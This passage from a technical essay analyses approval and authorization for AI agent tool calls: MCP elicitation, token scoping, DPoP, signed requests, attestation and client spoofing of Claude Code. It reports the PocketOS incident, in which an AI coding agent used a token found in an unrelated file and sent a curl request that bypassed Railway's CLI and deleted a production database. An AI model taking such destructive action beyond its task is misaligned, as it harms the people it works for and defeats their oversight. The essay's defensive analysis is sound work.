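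| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 0% | Refusal of most destructive calls |

If every host relayed elicitation, the improvement would be small, because so few servers have a question to relay.

Prompting for every tool not annotated as read-only or non-destructive would work far better. The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which a destructive tool is annotated as safe. Including tools that the researchers' program failed to flag raises this figure to at least 10.6% for all hosts. Hosts could catch some of these cases by skipping the prompt only for read-only tools, but this would add even more prompts.

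For tools that the program flagged but the models judged harmless, applications now ask the user in 32.5% of pairs. Under this rule, they would ask in 82.6%. The study didn't test how people respond to so many prompts, and it counted an approval step as present whether or not anyone reads it. A supervisor who has to approve four out of five harmless actions will probably stop reading the prompts and then approve the wrong refund as quickly as the rest.

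If every destructive tool failed closed, no pair would run unapproved, but the server would refuse in 71.0% of pairs with applications and 79.4% of pairs with all hosts. Most refusals would happen because the host doesn't relay elicitation. In 14.4% of all pairs, the server would refuse even though the host had prompted the user and the user had agreed, because the server has no evidence of the approval.

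The two elicitation changes would work much better together. If every host relayed servers' questions to the user and every destructive tool required an answer, an honest host would ask the user about each destructive call, and the server would not have to refuse calls because it couldn't reach the user. But thousands of server developers would have to change their code, and VS Code users would have to approve the same action twice.

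### A host that declares it asks for approval

To avoid those unnecessary refusals, Yao and colleagues propose a small addition to the protocol, a capability that lets a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then accept calls from hosts that make the declaration and reject calls from the others.

Such a declaration would help if the host were honest, but it would have to be precise. VS Code skips its prompt for tools marked read-only, Crush approves calls automatically when it runs without an interactive user, and many applications let people choose "always allow". A host could therefore truthfully declare that it asks for approval and still forward a refund that nobody saw. It would be more useful for the host to declare whether a person approved each call.

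A buggy host might declare that it asks for approval when it doesn't. When an error handler skips the prompt, as in the first section's example, the host will still make the declaration if it comes from a fixed setting elsewhere in the program. Developers could reduce this risk by having the code that receives the user's click also write the declaration, but a server couldn't check which of the two designs a host uses.

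A hostile client can make the declaration falsely, just as it could fill in the `approved` field in the first section. Yao and colleagues assume an honest host, so their results don't cover this case. The server can't ask for proof either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record a third party could verify.

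Elicitation has the same weakness when the question goes through the client. The contractor's dishonest employee can have the SDK declare support for elicitation, receive the question about order 881, show it to nobody and return `accept`. The server gets the same message it would have got if a supervisor had clicked to accept. A tool in T4 that relies on such a form therefore refuses unless the client reports an answer, but the server can't verify that a person gave it. The specification warns servers not to rely on a user identity that the client supplies, because the client can forge it, and the client can forge an answer just as easily.

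If the server fails open, the employee can avoid the approval prompt by leaving the elicitation capability out of that one request. The server then proceeds without requesting approval. Failing closed prevents this, but a dishonest client can still invent an answer.

To get an answer that the client can't fabricate, the server has to receive it by another route. MCP added one, *URL mode*, in November 2025. The server sends the client only a web address, and the user opens the page in a browser and deals with the server directly. An `accept` from the client then means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check for itself who has logged in and whether they have finished. MCP's designers intended this mode mainly for passwords, payments and access to other companies' services, but a server could use it for approvals too. A few servers in the study already reach the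 user outside the host, which works with any host, including the 32 that never prompt.

For the refund, the shop would also have to decide whose login to accept. To prevent phishing, MCP requires the person who completes an authorisation to be the one whose client started it. Here that person is the employee, who would be approving their own request. The shop's server would therefore have to contact the supervisor separately and accept only the supervisor's login. That stops the employee's modified SDK from answering for the supervisor, unless the supervisor has stayed logged in on a computer the employee can use. The shop could instead require a signature from the supervisor's own device, which a later section on agent payments covers.

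## The PocketOS deletion: a valid token used outside the intended client

A server can carry out an action that nobody approved even when the client is honest. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's production database at the hosting provider Railway with one request. The token in the request was valid, and Railway's API accepted it from anyone who held a copy.

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI code editor. It was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the disk storage that holds a database.

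The agent needed a Railway token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line program (CLI) could add and remove web domains. The agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, instead of the CLI to call `volumeDelete` in Railway's API. The volume held production data. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

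The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote the post on a Saturday, placed the deletion on the previous afternoon, and called 23 April the day before the deletion. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

### What the founder reported and what Railway confirmed

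A few days later, Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its head of solutions, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree about the call but differ about the token and the backups.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The call | One `volumeDelete` request with a token from a local file | The same |
| Confirmation or undo | None | None in the API; a 48-hour window in the web dashboard |
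| The token | Made for domains, with no warning that it could do more | Account-scoped, the broadest type |
| Narrower tokens | Don't exist; every token is "effectively root" | Exist, but the creation page didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Gone with the volume; the newest usable copy was three months old | Looked unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps offsite copies |

Railway recovered the data. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had reported the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data again. Many retellings still repeat Crane's first post, which predates the recovery and describes three months of lost bookings.

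Customers could not have counted on Railway recovering their data, though. On 13 April, another customer had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same API call and asked for any snapshot Railway might have (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's API documentation had the same warning.

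Crane is the only source for other parts of the story, including the token's purpose, the agent's search for it and the agent's rules. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an answer after the event from the text of the conversation. The rule it quoted was also about destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and applies to a hosting provider's API only by extension. Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery.

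### A request that bypassed Railway's own clients

Railway already had safeguards for deletions, but the dashboard's 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. A confirmation prompt in the CLI would not have helped either, because the agent took the CLI's token and used it without running the CLI.

Cursor ran the `curl` command, so an approval prompt in Cursor could have stopped it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" but doesn't say whether a prompt appeared or which commands Cursor could run without one. A local rule against the CLI's delete command would not have blocked the `curl` command, much as Claude Code's deny rules don't block other ways of starting the same program.

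Railway could see none of this. Abdelwahab describes the API's contract as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a *mutation* is an operation that changes data. A deployment script or a thief with a copy of the token would have sent the same request. Nothing in either account suggests that Cursor altered the command, so in the terms of the first section, Cursor was an honest client that forwarded a bad decision by the model.

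### Scope, audience and lifetime

A server can limit a token's *scope*, *audience* and *lifetime* without knowing anything about the program that uses it. The scope is the resources the token can reach and the operations it permits. The audience is the server that may accept the token, and the lifetime is how long it stays valid.

| Limit | Would it have stopped the PocketOS call? |
|---|---|
| Audience | No. The token was for Railway, and the agent sent it to Railway |
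| Lifetime | Yes, if the token had expired before the agent found it |
| Scope by resource | Yes for a token limited to staging; no for one that had to reach production |
| Scope by operation | Yes. A token for managing domains could not have deleted a volume |

The surest protection would have been a scope limited by operation, which could have restricted the token to the domain changes it was meant for. Railway apparently still doesn't offer such a scope for its API tokens. Railway's *Public API* lists account tokens, workspace tokens for one team's resources, and project tokens for one environment in one project. All three limit which resources a token can reach, but the documentation mentions no way to allow domain changes while forbidding deletions.

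So Crane was wrong that no narrower tokens existed. But Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed" is also too strong. If the domains belonged to the production system, a project token for them would have needed access to production, where the volume was. Customers had asked for finer control before. When a forum user called mariocodesforfun asked whether Railway had read-only access, the reply was that tokens inherit the user's own permissions.

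Railway does offer tighter limits through OAuth, a widely used standard in which a user logs in and grants an application limited access. According to Railway's guide for agents, the user picks the workspaces or projects to share, at one of three levels (viewer, member or admin), and the resulting token expires after an hour. A token left in a forgotten file would have stopped working by then. But an agent that works all day needs new tokens, which it usually gets with a *refresh token*. This lasts longer, and the client has to store it somewhere, perhaps in another file.

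### Tying a token to a key with DPoP

Railway's tokens, including the hourly ones, are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. A *sender-constrained token* works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key. One way to build one is DPoP, an internet standard defined in Fett, Campbell and colleagues' *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449). The following steps show how DPoP would work with the contractor's support application and the payment service from the refund example.

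1. The support application creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It asks the *authorization server*, which issues tokens, for access. With the request it sends a DPoP proof, a small signed message that contains the public key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and issues a token that is tied to that public key.
4. For every request to the payment service, the application signs a new proof and sends it along with the token.
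5. The payment service checks that the signature is valid, that the key is the one the token is tied to, and that the fields in the proof fit the request.

The proof for a refund request contains these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `htm` | The HTTP method, here POST | A proof for reading a record can't serve for changing it |
| `htu` | The address, without any query part | A proof for one address fails at another |
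| `iat` | The time of signing | The server can refuse old proofs |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | The server can refuse a proof it has seen before |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | The proof works only with that token |
| `nonce` | A value chosen by the server, if it uses this option | The client can't prepare proofs far in advance |

If the token leaks through a log file and somebody tries it from another computer, the payment service rejects it because the thief can't sign a proof. A stolen proof works only for requests to the same address and only for a short time, and it doesn't work at all if the server records each `jti`. Fett and colleagues note that keeping this record isn't always feasible, for example when several servers answer at one address and don't share records.

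How much DPoP would have protected the PocketOS database depends on where the private key was stored. If the CLI had kept it in a plain file next to the token, the agent could have read both and signed a proof. If the key had been in a hardware module that never releases it, the `curl` request with the bare token would have failed. But the agent could then have run the CLI, which is allowed to use the key, and neither account gives any reason to think that the agent would have stopped after the failed request.

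A hostile client that holds the key passes every check. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who uses a bank computer to sign proofs with future dates, then takes them to another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by supplying an unpredictable nonce, since nobody can sign a value they haven't received. Unlike the single-use nonces in the first section, a DPoP nonce may be used for many requests, as long as the server tracks the `jti` values. With the nonce, the employee has to keep using the bank computer but can still sign anything there.

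A DPoP proof also covers only the request's method and address, not the body, which contains the refund's amount and order number. The body was left out deliberately, because software between the client and server may rewrite parts of an HTTP message without changing its meaning, which makes it hard to ensure that the server checks the same bytes the client signed.

The omission would matter a great deal for Railway because its API uses GraphQL, a query language in which all operations go to a single address and the request body names the one to perform. A DPoP proof for adding a domain would have the same method and address as one for deleting a production volume.

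### Signing the request body

Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, define a more flexible standard, RFC 9421, in which the signer picks the parts of a message to sign. The body isn't one of those parts, so the signer covers it indirectly:

1. The support application computes a digest of the body, which says to refund 150 euros on order 881, and puts it in a header called `Content-Digest`.
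2. It lists the parts to sign, for example the method, the address, the time of signing and the `Content-Digest` header, and writes them out in a canonical form called the *signature base*.
3. It signs the signature base and adds the signature to the request.
4. The payment service rebuilds the signature base from the message it received and checks the signature. It also computes the digest of the body again and compares it with the header.

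If anything between the two machines has changed 150 to 1,500, the digests differ. TLS, which encrypts ordinary web connections, already prevents such changes, but only along one connection. When a company's gateway ends one TLS connection and opens another, it can read and rewrite the request, and the payment service cannot detect this.

This flexibility is risky because a signature that covers only the method and the address is valid under the standard but doesn't protect the amount. Backman and colleagues therefore require anyone who adopts the standard to specify which parts a signature must cover, and the payment service has to reject signatures that leave out `Content-Digest`. A drawback is that the digest no longer matches if a gateway merely reformats the JSON.

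The contractor's machine holds the signing key, so the dishonest employee can still enter 1,500 euros and sign the request. To verify that a supervisor agreed to this refund, the server needs an approval bound to the exact request. SecureClaw, described in a later section, provides such approvals.

### What MCP's authorisation rules require

The current MCP rules date from July 2026 and rely on bearer tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but implementations that support it over HTTP should follow an OAuth profile in which the client sends a bearer token in a header with every request. The profile doesn't build on DPoP or HTTP Message Signatures. One proposal, an eBay engineer's draft called *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), puts the token and proof that the client holds the key in one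 envelope.

The rules are strictest about audience. A client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must refuse tokens issued for any other audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass the client's token on to another service; the server must obtain its own. These rules matter because an MCP deployment may span several systems and organisations, as *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes. Without them, a malicious weather server could take a token it had received and try it on the refund server. Fett and colleagues considered audience restrictions too cumbersome for many deployments and preferred sender-constrained tokens to prevent such reuse. MCP makes audience restrictions compulsory, but they work only if the authorization server supports them.

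The rule on token lifetime is weaker, because authorization servers "should" issue short-lived tokens but aren't required to. If a client can't keep a secret, such as an application on a laptop, the authorization server must also replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. Scope can be fairly precise. If a token doesn't permit an operation, the server receiving the call should return an error naming the missing permission, and the client can then ask the user to grant it. The server may work out the required permission from the call's arguments, so the shop could demand one scope for refunds up to 100 euros and another for larger ones. A hostile client can't skip this check, but once it has the scope for larger refunds, it can use it for any refund above 100 euros until the token expires.

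An MCP server that runs on the same machine as its host shouldn't follow these rules and should instead take its credentials from the environment. Other programs running under the same user account can often read those credentials, which was roughly PocketOS's situation.

Railway now recommends its own remote MCP server to agents. The server issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to call, and an agent that finds an account token on disk can bypass the server and call the API directly. Abdelwahab's claim that, because of those tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

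### Delayed deletion and other limits on the server

In the week after the incident, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) explains that one `curl` command "shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". When a deletion request arrives, the server marks the volume, schedules its deletion and emails the owner a link to cancel. Railway also delays deleting the backups.

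The delay doesn't depend on the client, so it works the same for a careless agent, a faulty script and a thief, provided that every deletion goes through it and the same token can't cut it short. The old arrangement didn't meet the first condition. A Railway representative explained in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by a customer, sungkhum, that the dashboard and PocketOS's request had used different operations, and that only the dashboard's had a grace period.

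Customers soon ran into the costs:

- A volume that is waiting for deletion still takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on Railway's free plan couldn't redeploy a service because the old volume counted towards the limit.
- The volume also stays in the list. meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it.
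- Recovery can go wrong. The customer in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* attached a deleted volume to another service and still didn't manage to get the data back.

Somebody also has to notice the deletion within two days. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a small company whose data is deleted on a Friday afternoon has only until Sunday afternoon to notice. A company that deletes data for privacy reasons also has to wait two days before the data is permanently deleted. These drawbacks seem small compared with losing a production database, and Railway could reduce some of them, for instance by not counting volumes pending deletion towards the limit.

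Separate environments are another protection, as long as their credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a staging environment, and the agent later said it had assumed the deletion would stay there. But the account token worked in both environments, so the boundary between them had no effect. A project token for staging would have enforced that boundary. Using narrower tokens means having more of them to create, store and replace, which is probably why people make one broad token and keep it.

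Rate limits would not have helped, because the deletion took a single request and Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 an hour. Limits on amounts are more useful where harm adds up across requests. Besides checking each refund against the order, the payment service could cap the contractor's total at, say, 2,000 euros a day. This would limit how much a dishonest employee could steal before someone looked at the accounts, but it would also delay honest refunds on the day after a faulty delivery. A similar cap can't protect a production database, because one deletion is enough to cause the disaster.

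Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name, an SMS or an email. Typing the name wouldn't meet that condition, since an agent can send the name itself. A message to the owner's phone would work unless the agent can read the phone's messages, but it would stop every script that deletes temporary volumes at night, when nobody is there to answer. Railway's delay lets those scripts continue, which is a good reason to prefer it for deletions.

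A delay helps only if it comes before an action becomes irreversible, and some actions are irreversible immediately. The payment service can hold a refund for two days, though the customer may get impatient, but once the money has reached an account and left it again, recovering it depends on other people. A server can hold an email in a queue but can't retrieve it after delivery. Once a client has read data, the server can't undo the disclosure. The token in the PocketOS file could perform any API action open to its owner, and Railway's API also manages the variables where applications commonly keep their passwords. If the agent had requested those variables and sent them elsewhere, a 48-hour window would not have helped.

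## Anthropic's checks for the genuine Claude Code client

Railway accepted the PocketOS token from any program that sent it. Anthropic wants the credential for a Claude subscription to work only in its own applications, so its servers have to tell Claude Code apart from programs that imitate it.

### Subscriptions in other companies' programs

Users can pay for Claude through a flat monthly subscription or through the API, which charges per token. Heavy users save a lot with a subscription. At the start of 2026, the Max plan cost $200 a month, while one Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat thought a month of Claude Code could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people sign in with their Claude subscriptions. It sent headers (labels attached to a web request) that identified it to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code.

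In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking such programs. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness" (a harness is the software that drives a model). His main reason was that unofficial harnesses cause bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic can't diagnose.

Many developers thought the real reason was cost. Claude Code limits how fast a subscriber can use the model, and other harnesses could run all night without those limits. They were probably right, at least in part, because Anthropic has the same trouble diagnosing bugs when people pay by API key, yet it lets them use other companies' clients.

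David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the change "very customer hostile". The developer banteg thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or charged API prices retroactively. OpenCode's creator announced that the company would work with OpenAI to let users of OpenAI's coding agent use their subscriptions inside OpenCode.

The rules remained confusing. Anthropic changed its documentation to ban subscription credentials in "any other product, tool, or service", then said after an outcry that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. On 4 April, subscriptions stopped covering third-party tools such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said this was because Anthropic hadn't designed subscriptions for the way such tools use the model (Roboin,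 2026).

By July, one third-party agent showed subscribers a notice that Anthropic would bill their usage per token, as quoted in Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). Under this policy, a user may pay the wrong price if the server misidentifies their client.

Anthropic also relies on contracts. Its *Legal and compliance* requires companies that offer Claude Code inside their own products to leave the program unmodified, and requires each user to sign in with their own credentials.

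### Values computed inside the client

Any program can send a header with Claude Code's name, so the genuine client also sends values that are harder to imitate. Anthropic documents an *attribution block*, short text at the start of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). The block contains the client's version and a fingerprint computed from the conversation. If the server checks the fingerprint, one copied from a different conversation won't match. Anthropic's API reads the block and normally removes it before the model processes the prompt.

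Anthropic says the block is for attribution, or working out where traffic comes from. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* describes a separate cryptographic check of whether requests come from genuine copies of Claude Code.

The attribution block has also caused trouble for honest users. Before version 2.1.181, it included a token that changed with every request, which stopped some gateways from saving money by reusing the unchanged start of a prompt. Anthropic therefore offers a setting that omits the block. Before version 2.1.229, this setting also removed the block from requests to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. When the API declined those unidentified requests, auto mode failed on every action it sent to the classifier, even though the client was genuine and its user had only changed a documented setting.

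### The hidden marker

In mid-2026, users found another marker that Anthropic hadn't documented. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with exposing it, while Malwarebytes credits the developer Thereallo. If someone used Claude Code through a proxy, the program checked for a Chinese time zone and for a proxy address linked to China or a Chinese AI lab. It then encoded the result in the system prompt's date line through barely noticeable changes in date format and punctuation. LegitMichel777 traced the check to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, whose release notes didn't mention it.

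Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but AI labs there get access through proxy services that resell it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company has accused several Chinese labs of *distillation*, which here means training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Shihipar described the marker as an experiment against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and said the team had since built stronger protections and had meant to remove the marker. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported the rollback on 1 July.

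LegitMichel777 called the marker "a fundamental violation of user trust" and thought skilled attackers could easily bypass it. Malwarebytes objected that developers who give a tool access to their files and shell may expect bugs and some telemetry, but not a hidden channel. China soon warned users to uninstall Claude Code, while Anthropic defended the code as a security necessity (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*).

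The marker was also weak evidence of resale, because it would have flagged a foreign company's employee working in Shanghai through the company's own proxy. A hidden marker is useful only until someone reads the client closely, which happened here after about three months.

### Why a secret in the client proves little

A computed value is somewhat better evidence than a self-reported name, because an imitator has to learn how to compute it. But everything the genuine client needs for that computation, including any secret key, is on the user's machine. Whoever controls the machine can study the program and watch it run. If every copy of a release contains the same secret, anyone who extracts it can share it with everyone else.

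With DPoP, each client can create its own key, so a thief who extracts one key can't impersonate every other user. But the key doesn't identify the program that uses it.

Such a check still makes the client harder to imitate. Casual users won't bother, and a company that sells an imitation has to update it whenever the check changes. Anthropic releases new versions every few days, so it can change the check quickly, although its servers must keep accepting older genuine copies until people update.

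This may be good enough to enforce a pricing rule. If one subscriber in a hundred gets around the check, Anthropic loses some revenue. The payment company in the refund example has more to lose, because a single dishonest employee can send any number of false approvals.

### Judging a client by its traffic

A server can also study traffic without relying on a secret in the client. Anthropic attributed one distillation campaign to the Chinese lab MiniMax through request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

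This kind of analysis gives probabilities, so some honest users get blocked. If a service has 1,000,000 genuine clients and 5,000 imitations, a filter that catches 99% of imitations and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine clients would block 4,950 imitations and 1,000 genuine clients. About one block in six would be a mistake. In January, Anthropic's abuse filters banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to restore them.

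### Hardware-backed attestation, step by step

*Attestation* is evidence, produced by software or hardware, about which program is running on a machine. When a client computes a value to prove that it is genuine, it vouches for itself. Hardware-backed attestation makes a separate component vouch for it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published as RFC 9334, describe the general design. On the contractor's machine it could work like this:

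1. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, code in read-only memory computes a digest of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then computes a digest of the operating system's kernel, and the kernel does the same for the client SDK. Each digest goes somewhere that the measured program can't alter it.
2. **Fresh challenge.** A *verifier*, which is a server that the payment company trusts, sends the machine an unpredictable nonce.
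3. **Signed evidence.** An isolated component, such as a security chip, signs the digests and the nonce with a private key that never leaves it.
4. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature, relying on the manufacturer's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It also checks the nonce and compares the digests with those of approved software.
5. **Decision.** The verifier signs its result, and the payment service uses that result to decide whether to accept the refund request.

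If the employee deletes the approval prompt from the SDK, the SDK's digest no longer matches. The employee can't send old evidence either, because it contains the wrong nonce. But the nonce shows only that the chip signed recently. The digests may date from when the machine started, and the software may change immediately after the check.

The machine's owner must not be able to extract the signing key or change the measuring component. This is difficult to ensure because someone who has the device can attack it physically. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may therefore trust devices on its own premises but not devices that other people own. The payment company would be checking a machine on the contractor's premises.

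Attestation also reduces privacy, since the evidence reveals a lot about the machine and potentially its users. An attacker who learned that the machine runs outdated software would know what to attack.

### Phone apps and the OAuth draft

Phones suit attestation better than most computers, because the platform's maker controls the operating system and can vouch for an app. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity are services of this kind. A server would have to support each platform's format, so Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, propose a common one:

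1. The copy of the app on one phone creates a key pair and gathers evidence about itself, which can come from the platform.
2. It sends the public key and the evidence to a *client attester*, typically the app's own backend server.
3. The attester checks the evidence and confirms that the app holds the private key. It then signs a statement that contains the public key and an expiry time.
4. The app sends this statement to the authorization server with a fresh proof signed by its own key. The server can require the proof to include a fresh challenge.

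The fresh proof can be a DPoP proof. The app may reuse the attester's statement until it expires, so a long expiry would let a phone keep passing the check after someone had tampered with it. The authorization server must also tie refresh tokens to the app's key.

The twelfth revision appeared in October 2026. The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, has reached consensus on the draft. It still needs a write-up and further review before it can become a standard.

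The draft doesn't specify what evidence the attester should examine. It even allows a client without a backend to act as its own attester, in which case the server would again be relying on a self-report. A server therefore needs to know which attester signed the statement and how carefully that attester checks its clients. On a laptop, where the owner can usually replace any software, even a careful attester may have little reliable evidence to check.

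### An approved program can still behave badly

Attestation can show that a machine is running an approved program, but not that the program behaves well on hostile input. A genuine copy of Claude Code from before version 2.1.7 could have passed attestation even though its deny rules missed some symbolic links. The program's digest also stays the same when the model reads an email containing injected instructions. If the measurement leaves out the settings file, an injected command could switch off the deny rules without changing the digest.

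Attestation would make version checks more dependable, though, because a server could refuse a release with a known fault even if the user had edited the version number.

### ACLE-MCP: attesting the tool provider

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to the other end of the connection, the tool server. OAuth can establish that a host may use a tool server, but not which software will carry out the call. The provider might have reverted to an old version with a security flaw since the host connected, or an attacker might have replaced the program. Each time the host makes a protected call, ACLE-MCP checks the provider's *workload*, which is the running process, container or virtual machine that will serve the request.

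A verifier first appraises the workload. A separate service then issues a *lease*, a short-lived permission for one bounded call. The lease specifies:

- the workload that may run the call and how recent its appraisal must be
- the key that the sender must prove it holds
- the tool, the operation, the object and the permitted range of arguments
- limits on side effects and on which other services the tool may contact
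- an expiry time, a unique identifier and any requirement for a signed receipt

The lease allows only what both the host and the provider permit. If their policies conflict, the system denies access. Low-risk calls can continue to use ordinary OAuth.

The provider places an *execution gate* in front of the tool, and the tool runs only after a request passes all of the gate's checks. The gate checks the access token, then the lease's signature and expiry, then the sender's key. Next it confirms that the appraisal is recent and belongs to the right workload. Finally it checks whether someone has already used the lease and whether the request stays within its limits.

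The published algorithm marks a single-use lease as consumed only after the tool has run, although in the text the gate consumes it beforehand. Unless the gate locks the lease until then, two simultaneous requests could both pass. The tests that removed individual checks ran one request at a time, so they couldn't have revealed this.

Ding and colleagues compared five designs on four kinds of legitimate task and six kinds of attack, with ten repetitions each. All five allowed every legitimate task.

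| Design | Attacks blocked | Time within which 95% of normal requests finished |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Attestation when the host connects | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Rules on requests and their order, no attestation | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived capability, no fresh attestation | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.34 ms |

The third design blocked five of the six kinds of attack without any attestation, so most of this result comes from ordinary checks on the request. ACLE-MCP took 25.7% longer than OAuth alone. That figure is rough, because it is based on only 40 normal requests per design, and two designs with more checks were slightly faster than OAuth alone.

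Another experiment tested attestation more directly. The full system blocked all 190 attack attempts. Without attestation and the link between lease and workload, it let through 30, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched workloads. Removing the freshness check let through 20, as did removing the proof of the sender's key. Each check therefore stops the attacks designed to test it, but the counts don't measure how common such attacks are, because the researchers chose how many of each kind to include.

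The researchers also varied the maximum age of an appraisal. With a limit of 50 milliseconds, the system blocked every attack that exploited the delay between appraisal and execution. At 500 milliseconds it blocked 60%, and at five seconds it blocked none. A 50-millisecond limit is feasible on a local test system, but an appraisal from a verifier on another continent might be too old by the time it arrives.

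The main experiments used simulated OAuth, workload appraisal and proof of the sender's key. Separate integration tests used real OAuth tokens and an MCP server, and an optional test checked signed evidence from a virtual security chip. The design assumes that the host, the verifier, the lease issuer and the gate are trustworthy, and that no route to the tool bypasses the gate. It doesn't address prompt injection.

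### If the client were the attested party

ACLE-MCP protects a host from compromised software at the tool provider. It trusts the host, so it doesn't protect the payment company from a dishonest contractor. In a reversed version, the contractor's machine would produce the evidence and a verifier chosen by the payment company would check it. The gate could stay in front of the payment service, where the contractor can't remove it. The design would have to let only the attested SDK use the sender's private key, because an edited copy could otherwise sign requests with it.

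Producing trustworthy evidence would be harder for Claude Code than in ACLE-MCP, where the provider cooperates with the attestation and the threat is the provider's application software. The owner of the machine running Claude Code may be the attacker, so the hardware has to resist someone with physical access to it.

The verifier would also need an up-to-date list of approved software. Claude Code has frequent releases, and each runs on many combinations of operating systems, settings and plugins. A strict list would reject many legitimate machines, and loosening it might let through a machine with its approval rules switched off. The list would also exclude people who prefer OpenCode or write their own client, even if their software behaved correctly.

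If all this worked, the payment company would know that an approved SDK, with its approval prompt intact, had requested the 150-euro refund. It still wouldn't know whether the supervisor had answered the prompt, because the employee could have done so.

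## MCP's requestState: server data kept by the client

A server can leave data with an untrusted client as long as it can detect any changes when the data comes back. MCP has relied on this since its 28 July 2026 revision, which removed sessions and changed how a server asks the user a question during a tool call.

### Why MCP dropped sessions

A busy service usually runs as several identical copies, called *instances*, and a load balancer sends each request to one of them. Under the previous revision, a client opened a session with a handshake and attached the session's ID to every later request. One instance held the session's data in memory, so all of those requests had to go to that instance. Google, which helped design the July revision, "hit a hard wall" when it tried to run MCP servers this way across its cloud.

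Questions to the user were especially hard to handle. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) describes a typical case in which instance A asks a question over an open connection, but the answer arrives as a separate request at instance B while A is still waiting. The operator could give all instances a shared database, but that is expensive, and the whole service may stop if the database fails. Or the load balancer could send each client to the same instance every time, but this spreads the work unevenly and loses the call if that instance stops. The user might also take days to answer.

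Roth and colleagues blame these difficulties for the low adoption of elicitation on remote servers, which may partly explain why Yao and colleagues found so few tools that use it. Supabase, a database company, runs its MCP server without sessions. In the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), it welcomes the change because its tools can now request confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

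Sessions were also a poor place to store data. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session for as long as they ran. A shopping basket tied to the session would be lost after each call in ChatGPT but shared across all conversations in most desktop applications.

### How a server pauses a call

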